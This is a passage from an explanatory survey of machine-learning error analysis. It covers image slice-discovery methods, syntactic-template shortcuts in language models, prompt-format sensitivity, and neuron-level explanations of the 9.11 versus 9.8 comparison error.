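| Main method | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Same photographs, compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Photographs closer to the description than to the object's name, compared with all photographs of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The order and Domino's significant lead over random errors hold in all three versions, so the study is better evidence that Domino helps than of how often people are right. Some of the 20-point gaps may be chance, because an estimate from 15 photographs has a standard error of about 11 points if the network's true accuracy on a group is 75%. The test photographs also came from the same pool as the slices and may have included some of the pictures that had suggested the hypothesis.

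Participants found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors. On average, a description matched 12.9 of the 20 photographs in a Domino slice, 12.8 in a PlaneSpot slice and 8.8 in a random sample. Earlier studies often treated a good match as a sign that an algorithm was working.

In this study, the number of photographs a description fitted did not predict whether it was correct. Across the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the correlation between that number and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices.

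People also described the same slice differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three disagreed on 30%. For one slice where they agreed, all three wrote that the network struggled with broccoli on pizza. The researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators did, which is a generous standard. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which asked for a single concept even when a slice seemed to contain several.

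### How a neat group can mislead

Suppose a collection contains 200 photographs of zebras with people, and a network finds the zebra in 180 of them. This 90% success rate may be no lower than its rate on zebras without people. But an algorithm designed to return errors may put the 20 failures in one group, and a viewer who sees only that group concludes that people in the picture confuse the network. The example is adapted from one that Plumb and colleagues use to warn against judging a group by its own error rate.

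The description fits all 20 pictures, but the algorithm has picked the failures from a category and left out the successes. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is why a description's fit was unrelated to its correctness in their study. This resembles reading errors without checking the base rate, but is harder to notice because the group already comes with an error rate. That rate applies only to the pictures the algorithm chose, while the viewer's description also covers many others.

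Barlow is less prone to this problem. Each branch of its tree contains every image that meets the same condition on a feature, including those the model got right, so a figure such as 32% for dogs without collars is calculated with the successes included. It can still mislead if the person misnames the feature. The evaluation by Singla and colleagues included 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft. All of them could describe at least one of the two groups of failures they saw, and ten could describe both. The study did not check whether the model did worse on new images that fitted their descriptions.

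Another way to include the successes is to compare each group of difficult images with similar easy ones. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, in *What could go wrong?*, did this with networks that label the contents of street scenes. They split the images into easy ones, on which a network was confident, and hard ones, on which it was not. They clustered each set using CLIP embeddings and paired each hard cluster with the most similar easy one. Then they looked for sentences that described the hard cluster but not the easy one.

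On IDD, a set of road scenes, the sentences closest to a hard cluster applied to an average of 72% of the cluster's pictures, but only 2% of those sentences named a condition in which the network was clearly less confident than usual. Removing the sentences that also described the easy cluster raised this share to 38%. On ACDC, a set taken in difficult driving conditions, the same step lowered the share from 44% to 24%. Many of the hard pictures there were taken at night, but so were those in the closest easy clusters, so "taken at night" was removed even though the network did worse at night. Comparing a group of errors with similar successes therefore helps only if the successes lack the feature associated with the errors.

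### Where a model fails and why it fails

Suppose "broccoli on pizza" passes Johnson's test and the network does miss broccoli more often when it is on pizza. The developer now knows *where* the network fails, but not *why*, or whether removing the pizza would help. The result shows only that the named property is more common among the errors than among the successes, which was also true of the snow in the photographs from two cameras.

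The network could miss broccoli on pizza for several reasons. The training set may contain very few examples. The network may have learned to associate broccoli with meat and potatoes on a dinner plate. The people who labelled the training photographs may have marked many of these pictures as pizza and overlooked the broccoli. Or the pieces may be small and half covered in cheese, in which case the network would also miss broccoli under a cheese sauce.

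The first three explanations match the types of slice that Eyuboglu and colleagues planted in their tests: *rare* slices, *correlation* slices and *noisy label* slices. More photographs would help with a rare slice, while a correlation slice needs pictures that break the link between broccoli and dinner plates, and a noisy label slice needs corrected labels. A group of failures and its name can look the same in all three cases.

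The planted failures in Plumb's experiments show the same gap between where a model fails and why it fails. A viewer who described one group as "pictures with both a square and a circle" would correctly identify where the model failed. It failed there because the researchers had mislabelled such pictures in the training data, which nothing in the test images showed. An algorithm could score 100% on such a test without providing any evidence about causes.

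People using Barlow are also asked to judge whether a feature is spurious or merely overemphasised. The markings on a syringe, for example, are a genuine clue that the model may rely on too much. One practitioner who saw a feature resembling a hair detector said that a model should not use it for seat belts. The practitioner was judging which features a model ought to use, and the model may not actually use this one.

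When ordinary software crashes, it usually produces a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the crash. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* points out that a trained model produces no equivalent when it gives a wrong answer. Developers have to find the reason another way, such as by changing one property of the input or checking the training labels.

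### Letting a language model propose the names

Newer methods use AI systems for more of the naming. *VISLIX* (2025) groups objects within images by their embeddings, has a language model summarise each group, and lets experts explore the results on screen. HiBug2 (2025) has a vision-language model tag each object, then searches for combinations of tags that go with errors. These accounts of VISLIX and HiBug2 come from *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple. The method in *GH-ESD* starts with descriptions and then looks for images that match them.

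The first step is to give a language model a short description of the task, such as detecting bicycles, and ask what might make it difficult. The answers might include "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model also writes captions for parts of sampled images, and the language model turns recurring details in the captions into further hypotheses.

The vision-language model then checks every description against every object, including those the detector got right. For each pair it answers whether the object fits, and the method converts the relative strength of "yes" and "no" into a score from 0 to 1:

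score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the numbers the model computes for the two answers before choosing one. If a description names a real weakness, the detector should make more errors on objects with higher scores. The method sorts the objects that score above 0.5 by score and measures how steeply the error rate rises over successive stretches of the list. It keeps the description if the steepest rise passes a threshold.

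"Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed this test, while "very distant cars" did not. Because the test counts successes as well as failures, it avoids the problem of the zebras with people. However, taking the steepest of many stretches makes it easier for a description to pass by chance, especially since a stretch may contain as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version based on rank correlation, with a correction for testing many descriptions, and it performed about as well.

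For the evaluation, three experts looked through the errors of several detectors and defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Annotators then marked the objects that belonged to each kind, which took 1,500 hours including work on a matching set for image segmentation. GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions, of which 74% were related to one of the 21 kinds, and together they covered 90% of the kinds. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% were related to one of the kinds, and together they covered 71%.

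These figures probably overstate GH-ESD's performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that proposed GH-ESD's hypotheses, also judged whether two descriptions were related. The researchers had also replaced every error outside the experts' categories with the correct answer, so the data contained no other failures to find or to cause confusion. Another measure used annotators' labels, rather than the language model, to check whether the ten best-matching objects for each failure belonged to it. On average, 73% did for GH-ESD, compared with 63% for HiBug2.

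The main experiments did not test the surviving descriptions on a separate set of photographs. This matters less for the hypotheses that the language model wrote from the task description alone, because they were not based on the photographs. The hypotheses based on captions were tested on the same collection that the captions described, so a pattern peculiar to that collection could both lead to a description and confirm it.

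Zhang and colleagues used one description, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to find new cases in COCO's training set, then gave those cases more weight when retraining a detector. Its average precision on bicycles, a combined score for finding them and avoiding false alarms, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on all the bicycle pictures raised it to 28.6. The description was evidently specific enough to find useful training examples. But the two retraining methods also differed in other ways, and they did not test giving extra weight to some other group. The gain therefore does not show that people in front of bicycles had caused the original errors.

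The purple-dot test by Janizek and colleagues gives stronger evidence of a cause, because it changed the images themselves.

### What these methods cannot group or name

An algorithm that groups images by their embeddings can only find differences that the embeddings represent. When Eyuboglu and colleagues changed only Domino's embeddings of photographs, replacing CLIP's with the activations of the model under review, the share of correct images among the ten most typical of a slice fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The drop was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on a shortcut has to represent it. In Plumb's tests on images of drawn shapes, every method was less likely to find a failure that depended on whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture.

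Methods that choose from a prepared list are also limited because the list may leave out unexpected reasons for failure, as Csurka and colleagues acknowledge of theirs. GH-ESD has no fixed list, but it depends largely on the difficulties a language model predicts from the task description, which favours apparent features that people already suspect. Hypotheses written from that description alone scored 62% on the measure where the full method scored 73%, while those drawn from the images alone scored 21%.

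A non-apparent feature can still shape the groups. Ramos and colleagues found that some networks trained on images and captions represent JPEG compression. An algorithm using such a network might therefore put heavily compressed photographs in one slice. A viewer who could not see the compression would look for something else the pictures shared, and might write "trains in stations" if many came from the same website about trains. That description could fit nearly every picture in the slice, and could even pass Johnson's test if most station photographs in the collection were heavily compressed.

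## Questions answered by their grammar: sentence patterns as a hidden cause

A reader can miss what a language model is responding to even though every character is on the page, because people read for meaning and seldom notice how a sentence is built. Compression in a photograph, by contrast, is itself hard to see.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied models that link a grammatical pattern with a subject area. They call the pattern a *syntactic template*, a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in the training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most training questions with this template are about countries, a model could learn to answer any question with that template by naming a country, and would then get questions about other subjects wrong. Any reader could work out the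 template, but few people reviewing a wrong answer would suspect that it caused the error, so it is a non-apparent feature.

### Separating grammar, subject and meaning

In ordinary text, grammar, subject and meaning tend to change together. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* separates them by rewriting each prompt in several ways:

| Version | Example | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Kept | Kept |
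| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Broken |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Broken |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept |

The disfluent version replaces words with random ones of the same part of speech.

"Where is Paris undefined?" has no correct answer. If a model replies "France", something in the prompt other than the question's meaning must have led it there. It could be the grammatical template, or it could be the word "Paris", which a model may associate with France whatever the rest of the sentence says.

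To separate these two, Shaib and colleagues also put each subject into a template from a different kind of fact. A model that simply links Paris with France should do so in any sentence, while a model that relies on the template should do worse when the template changes. Tests like this are necessary whenever two cues always coincide in training. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* gives a simple example, a language model trained to tell Spanish code from English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted by language, not by whether the text was code.

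### What OLMo-2 learned

The main experiment used openly released OLMo-2 language models with about 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers further trained these models on 21,606 statements built from facts in Wikipedia. Each statement named a subject, such as a city, and ended with the answer the model had to learn.

Each kind of fact had its own template. In the one for countries, the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. The wording was deliberately vague so that it wouldn't hint at geography.

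The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy with the template that was paired with that kind of fact in training, and the second is the accuracy with a template that was paired with another kind of fact.

| Version of the prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
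| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Borrowing a template's exact wording lowered accuracy by 0.41 to 0.54, even though the subject and expected answer stayed the same. This counterfactual edit shows that sentence form affects how often the model errs. The largest model had the largest drop. Versions of OLMo-2 without instruction training showed a similar pattern.

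Some of these errors are debatable, because the statements are so vague that only the template indicates which fact about the subject to supply. When the researchers put the United Kingdom into the country template, they expected "London", but the model gave "England". For Catalonia they expected "Spain", but they used a template that had accompanied facts about what type of thing the subject is, and the model gave "province". Both answers are reasonable given the questions these templates stood for in training. Calling the template a spurious signal assumes that the model should have ignored it, but in this dataset a model that did so would often have had to guess which fact was wanted.

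It is unclear how much of the effect comes from grammar. Replacing words with synonyms lowered performance by at most 0.02. Paraphrasing, which changes the grammar but keeps the meaning, lowered it by 0.40 in the smallest model, 0.17 in the middle one and 0.10 in the largest. This suggests that sentence structure matters, though less in larger models.

The disfluent prompts suggest that grammar alone is not enough. They keep the sequence of parts of speech, but in all three models accuracy was slightly lower with the subject's own template than with a borrowed one. The synonym and antonym versions also keep small words such as "is", "to" and "a" in their places, while the disfluent version of the country statement keeps only "to". The models may have learned the positions of familiar small words as much as the sequence of parts of speech. A further test could keep those words in place and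 scramble the rest.

### Could the model be repairing the question?

A person who reads "Where is Paris undefined?" might assume the question contains a mistake and answer "France". If a model did the same, its answer would be sensible and would not be evidence of a shortcut.

People find sense in very odd sentences. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, asked people to rate how much sense 200 sentences made, from 1 to 7. The sentences came from datasets of implausible or nonsensical language. The average rating was about 3.9, and it rose to about 5.3 after a small language model supplied a situation in which the sentence might be used. Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest score, then a 6 after a model described lightning that made the figures in a picture seem to move. Raters agreed only weakly, but the study shows that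 small models can supply a plausible context for an odd sentence.

All the templates express the same vague association between two things, so a model that worked out this intended meaning and answered from it should do equally well with any of them. With antonyms, the model tested did better with the subject's own template than with borrowed ones, by 0.37 to 0.49. This rules out the simplest kind of repair, in which the model recovers the intended meaning and answers from that alone.

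The experiment does not rule out that the model repairs the question to match a sentence remembered from training. Each kind of fact had only one wording in training, so a model may treat the antonym version as a damaged copy of that wording and answer as if it were the original. This would be both repair and reliance on the sentence's form. A useful control would be to train another copy of the model with every template used equally often for every kind of fact, which should remove the advantage of a subject's own template. Shaib and colleagues report no such control.

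The antonym prompts have a more basic problem. The antonym version of the country statement says that the subject "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" the country. Lacking a detachment is roughly the same as having a connection, so a model that read this sentence correctly would still answer with the country. The paper treats the similar scores for synonyms and antonyms as a sign that syntax can override meaning, but this template largely preserves the original meaning.

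The disfluent prompts are the clearest nonsense. The country version reads "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under". When these prompts used the subject's own template, the models gave the expected answer 13% to 24% of the time. Zewe writes in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that the models "often" answered completely nonsensical questions correctly, which is too strong for these results. The subject's own template gave no advantage, so the models' knowledge that, for example, Paris goes with France better explains the correct answers. A reply of "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" would therefore be weak evidence that the model relied on grammar.

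In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions out of random words, gave each four random options and chose the "correct" one by chance. The words gave no clue to the answer, so a model should score about 25%. Before each question, the model saw five solved examples. When the researchers put the correct answer in the same position in the examples and the questions, some of the 13 models scored above 95%.

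Some models, such as OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, explicitly referred to the earlier answers in their reasoning. A person might reasonably do the same after seeing five answers of C in a row, but on a real exam the score would look like evidence of knowledge. Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with dashes and had the models write out their chosen option. Several models' scores fell close to 25%, though others stayed at around 50%.

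### Prompts from ordinary training data

The OLMo-2 experiment shows that a model can learn to depend on a sentence's form when form and subject coincide perfectly in the training data. To see whether this happens with less artificial data, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of tasks, each with a fixed set of prompt templates. One task, Sentiment140, is to classify a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Another, E-SNLI, is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

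The researchers tried each tweet or pair of sentences with several of the original prompts. They called the prompts that the model answered correctly "in-domain" and the others "cross-domain", then tested reworded versions of both. The table lists in-domain accuracy first.

| Model | Sentiment140, synonym | Sentiment140, disfluent | E-SNLI, synonym | E-SNLI, disfluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.31 |
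| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.63 / 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.74 |

Most of the synonym scores drop sharply, but the way the researchers sorted the prompts would produce a drop even without any link between grammar and subject. Suppose a model classifies a tweet correctly with three prompts and wrongly with two. Swapping one word for a synonym barely changes a prompt, so the three will probably succeed again and the two will probably fail again. The drop shows that the model's answers depend on the wording in a fairly stable way, but it doesn't show why. It would be better to sort the prompts by the tasks they accompany in the training data, which is public for OLMo-2.

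The intended task is also much easier to guess here than in the OLMo-2 experiment, because the antonym prompts that the paper prints for Sentiment140 still contain the tweet and the three options. A model could ignore a strange instruction such as "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" and classify the tweet anyway. Neither grammar nor meaning easily explains why GPT-4o scored twice as high on E-SNLI with random words in the instruction as with synonyms.

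Some of the groups also seem tiny. Llama-4-Maverick's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all exact sixths and GPT-4o-mini's are all exact eighths, as if they came from six and eight prompts. The paper calls the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models trained on FlanV2. It attributes Llama-4's nearly flat scores on E-SNLI to memorisation rather than reliance on templates. It did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The paper also reports that learned links between sentence patterns and subjects can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

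### Typos, separators and paraphrases

Grammar is one of many formal details that can change a model's answer. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounts some earlier studies that found this. In 2022 Webson and Pavlick showed that models could do well even when the instructions were nonsensical. In 2024 Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts and saw scores vary by up to 76 percentage points.

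Su and colleagues changed the single character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three small open models. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". A reviewer reading GPT-4o's wrong answers would see the question marks but have little reason to suspect that they caused the errors.

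Part of such a gap can come from how the answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts and compared two scoring methods. One used fixed rules, such as comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options, while the other had a language model judge whether the answer was right. On a science exam, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the prompts was 0.28 with the fixed rules and 0.005 with the judge.

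Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. When people checked a sample of the responses, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 prompts. For the other 27%, whether the model got the question right depended on the prompt, and a reviewer who saw only one prompt could easily blame the topic for an error.

Recent models withstand some changes to a question's wording or formatting better than others. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. Among word-level changes such as typos and extra spaces, the most harmful lowered average scores by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The most harmful paraphrase lowered them by only 0.4 points for Claude and at most 1.2 for the six open models, but by 5.7 for GPT-5. One kind of paraphrase changed the syntax,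 so these results suggest that unfamiliar grammar does little damage to most models on ordinary exam questions. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have put the questions into a standard style that models handle well. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it less robust than it is in normal use.

Typos, missing small words and extra spaces still lowered Claude's score by 2.4 points on average when it reasoned step by step, compared with 2.8 points when it did not.

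*CombEval* (2026) found less dependence on wording in a newer model. It tested models on counting problems written in two forms, an automatically generated template and a natural rewrite with the same logical structure. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.76% lower when it had to get both forms right than when it was tested on the template alone. GPT-5.1 and two other models lost more, so some of their correct answers depended on which form they saw.

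Newer models may also reject nonsense instead of answering it. According to The Stack's *claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted illogical prompts at least half the time until late 2025, when Claude models began to challenge them, eventually in more than 90% of cases. Those prompts contained faulty ideas rather than scrambled words, so the result does not show how the models would handle "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". Still, a test that let models reject the question as nonsense would separate deliberate guesses from automatic answers better than one that counts only "France".

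## Why a model ranks 9.8 below 9.11: looking for causes inside the network

Rewording a prompt can show that its form affects the answer, but someone has to guess what to change. Another approach is to record a network's activations while it produces a wrong answer and look for the ones that contributed to the error.

A well-known arithmetic mistake became an early test of this approach. In July 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral model all answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, according to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). That October, the non-profit research lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool for inspecting language models. Meng, Huang and colleagues there used it on a Llama model that ranked 9.8 below 9.11. Some of the neurons contributing to the answer were tied to Bible verses, the September 11 attacks and gravity.

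Few people reading the question would think of Bible verses, but the explanation is appealing once someone suggests it. Verse 9:8 comes before verse 9:11, just as 8 September comes before 11 September.

### How Monitor finds a suspect

A *neuron* is a unit in the network that outputs one number, its activation, for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Monitor works in four steps:

1. It scores the neurons, either by how active they are or by *attribution*, an estimate of how much each one pushed the model towards a chosen word in the answer.
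2. It looks up a short description of each high-scoring neuron.
3. It groups neurons with similar descriptions, so that the user sees a cluster such as "Bible verses" instead of a long list.
4. It lets the user switch off a cluster, usually by setting its activations to zero, and run the question again. This is an *ablation*.

The usual way to estimate attribution is

attribution = a × ∂s/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation and s is the model's score for the chosen word. The second term is how fast s changes as a changes. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a rate of 0.2 gets an attribution of 0.6, so switching it off should lower the score by about 0.6. This assumes that the rate stays the same all the way down to zero, which is often untrue, so the ablation is a necessary check.

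The descriptions come from a separate project, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), in which Choi, Huang and colleagues trained a language model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. On automated measures, the trained model's descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

When the Transluce team switched off the neurons tied to Bible verses, the model's accuracy on number comparisons rose by 21 percentage points.

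### What the gain shows

The ablation is much better evidence than the neurons' activity alone, because it changed something inside the network and the error rate changed with it. But it does not show that these neurons were special, or that their connection with the Bible mattered.

A comparison has only two possible answers, so an intervention that changes a wrong answer is likely to produce the right one. Suppose a test has 70 pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, and 30 like 9.3 and 9.48. A model that compares the digits after the point as whole numbers gets the first kind wrong and the second kind right. An ablation that made the model guess would raise its score from 30% to about 50% without improving how it handles decimals. Scoring the two kinds of pair separately would reveal the problem, because accuracy on the second kind would fall from 100% to about 50%.

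Switching off other neurons is another useful control, but the choice of neurons matters. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) tested several controls on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while looking for neurons the model can't do without. When neurons were chosen at random, nearly 10% of all neurons had to be removed before accuracy on all four benchmarks fell to zero. Removing a much smaller set with unusually large weights lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 0.50 to 0.30. Random neurons are therefore a weak control. A fairer control for the Bible-verse neurons would be a set of the same size with similar attribution scores but unrelated descriptions. These experiments measured damage, so they don't show how often an ablation improves a model's answers.

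The label "Bible verses" is also uncertain. Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, and ablating a neuron removes its response to all of them. A neuron that responds to verse numbers might also respond to section numbers in contracts. A neuron can also be active without explaining the error. The gravity neurons may have been active because acceleration due to gravity is about 9.8 metres per second squared, but that doesn't explain why the model would rank 9.8 below 9.11.

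A user commenting on *Introducing Transluce* reported a similar repair after Llama answered that "berry" contains no r's. The user suppressed neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and the model gave the correct answer of two. But one corrected answer is not enough to tell whether suppressing some other cluster would also have worked.

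Research on addition provides an example of stronger evidence. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that seem to account for most of that layer's contribution to sums. The model still got 86% of sums right with every other neuron in that layer switched off, compared with 95% normally. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that switching off only those 28 neurons cut accuracy from 94.6% to 23.6%. So the 28 neurons are necessary for most sums and, within their layer, nearly sufficient. A comparable test of the Bible explanation would be to activate the Bible-verse neurons during comparisons the model gets right and see whether it starts to make the mistake.

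### Other explanations of the same mistake

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to how models split text into tokens. On this account, 9.11 becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and the model compares the last tokens. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), a small Qwen model wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), an even smaller reasoning model avoided the mistake with 8.11 and 8.9 by first rewriting 0.9 as 0.90.

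Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that models' wrong answers to arithmetic problems often differ from the right ones in scattered digits instead of being close in value. By reading and altering activations, they found that the models represent each digit separately. Such a model has no single quantity for 9.8 to compare directly with one for 9.11.

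Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found that models mix two readings of digits, as numbers and as strings of characters. For example, 199 and 200 are neighbours as numbers but have no characters in common, while the strings 100 and 900 differ by only one character. When the researchers asked models how similar pairs of whole numbers were, a combination of numerical distance and string distance matched the answers. Telling the model which reading to use reduced the mixing but did not eliminate it.

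This account is compatible with Transluce's. In Bible verses, dates and software versions, 9.11 comes after 9.8, and a model may be influenced by one of these settings when the question calls for decimals. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake when 16x Eval asked it which *version* is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. It chose 9.9 and explained its choice with decimal arithmetic.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), the study closest to Transluce's, examines how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compares 9.8 and 9.11. The model failed every time when the question appeared between "Q:" and "A:", and succeeded every time in a plainer format ending in "Answer:". Both prompts contain the same two numbers, so the way the model splits them into tokens can't be the whole explanation.

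Sandoval first suspected eight neurons that were more active in the failing format, but steering them towards their values in the successful format did not correct the answer. Replacing the failing prompt's attention output at layer 10 of the network's 32 with the successful prompt's did correct it. *Attention* is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The reverse swap produced the mistake in the successful prompt. The same replacement at layer 9 or 11 did not correct the failing prompt's answer.

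The effect appears in both directions, which makes this stronger evidence than a one-way ablation. It suggests that attention at layer 10 carries information about the prompt that decides the answer, though it doesn't identify that information. The swapped-in activations came from a run that was already leading to the other answer, so they may contain many differences besides the relevant one.

Some of the paper's details are hard to accept. The 1,000 trials behind the main result used a setting that should make a model give the same answer each time, so they are close to one observation repeated. The paper also reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered attention units in layer 10 are enough for the repair, based on 50 trials of every possible combination of even or odd units. Testing them all would take more than six million trials, but the paper puts its total at over 3,000. An appendix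 also prints the failing format as its example of the successful one.

The most informative result may be a small table of five number pairs:

| Pair | Answer in the "Q: A:" format | Did the layer-10 repair work? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Yes |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | No |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Not needed |

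If the model simply compared 11 with 8, it should also have compared 12 with 7 and failed on the third pair. The Bible explanation has the same problem, since verse 8:7 comes before verse 8:12. Both failures involve a number ending in .11. This might support the September 11 explanation, or it might be chance, since the list is so short. Transluce and Sandoval may have found different parts of one process, because a change in attention at layer 10 could affect neurons in later layers.

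A network that gives the wrong answer might still contain the correct comparison. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) asked models to compare numbers written in different notations. Simple classifiers could read the correct comparison from the activations fairly accurately, but the models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). If the same is true of 9.8 and 9.11, the error would come from how the network uses the comparison.

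Newer models get the original question right. In a poll by Opper, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered that 9.11 is not bigger than 9.9. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 were also right about 9.8 and 9.11 when Opper asked in Japanese. The question is now so famous that it may have been in these models' training data, and errors on related problems lasted longer. In 2025, United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reported that GPT-5 in one mode answered x = −0.21 instead of 0.79 for 10.9 = x + 10.11. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* found that the model solved 5.9 = x + 5.11 about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line and about 10% when the same text was split over three lines.

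### Sparse autoencoders and unknown concepts

Because one neuron can respond to many things, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to look for cleaner units. An SAE is a small network trained on another network's activations. It converts the activations x into a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version, f sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. A common training goal is to make

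‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the values in z)

as small as possible. The first part penalises a poor copy. The second penalises having many active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, a typical SAE turns 2,304 numbers per token into 73,728 features, of which perhaps 160 are active at once.

The features start without names, so a language model usually reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label, such as "Arabic text". Natural-language autoencoders, a newer kind of tool, produce sentences directly.

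Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer an explanation for the mixed record of SAEs. They distinguish tasks that start with a known concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks that look for an unknown one, such as finding what the headlines that people click on have in common.

The poor results come mostly from the first kind of task. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks that involved detecting known concepts, and those using SAE features did no better than those using the original activations. Peng and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction of the activations can't contain more information than the activations themselves. Prompting a model to write about a chosen concept also worked better than turning up an SAE feature.

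Their successful examples are of the second kind. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began, which suggested the model had chosen its rhyme in advance. Interventions on these features supported this. In another study, using SAE features led to more statistically significant hypotheses about text data than other methods, including asking a language model for ideas.

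Error analysis often requires this second kind of search. Adebayo's engineer could have detected the hospital tag with a concept test, but only if she had thought to test for tags. An SAE can turn up a concept that no one has listed. Peng and colleagues add that a misleading result need not do much harm, because researchers can label the data for the named concept and check the pattern without the SAE.

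That check protects against mislabeled features. It doesn't show that the model uses the concept, and it works only if the researchers account for how many concepts they tried. An SAE may also offer little that the neurons don't. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared the 28 addition neurons with features from a *transcoder*, a close relative of the SAE. Switching off 87 addition features lowered accuracy to 30.6%, and switching off the 28 neurons lowered it slightly more.

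### Do trained features beat random ones?

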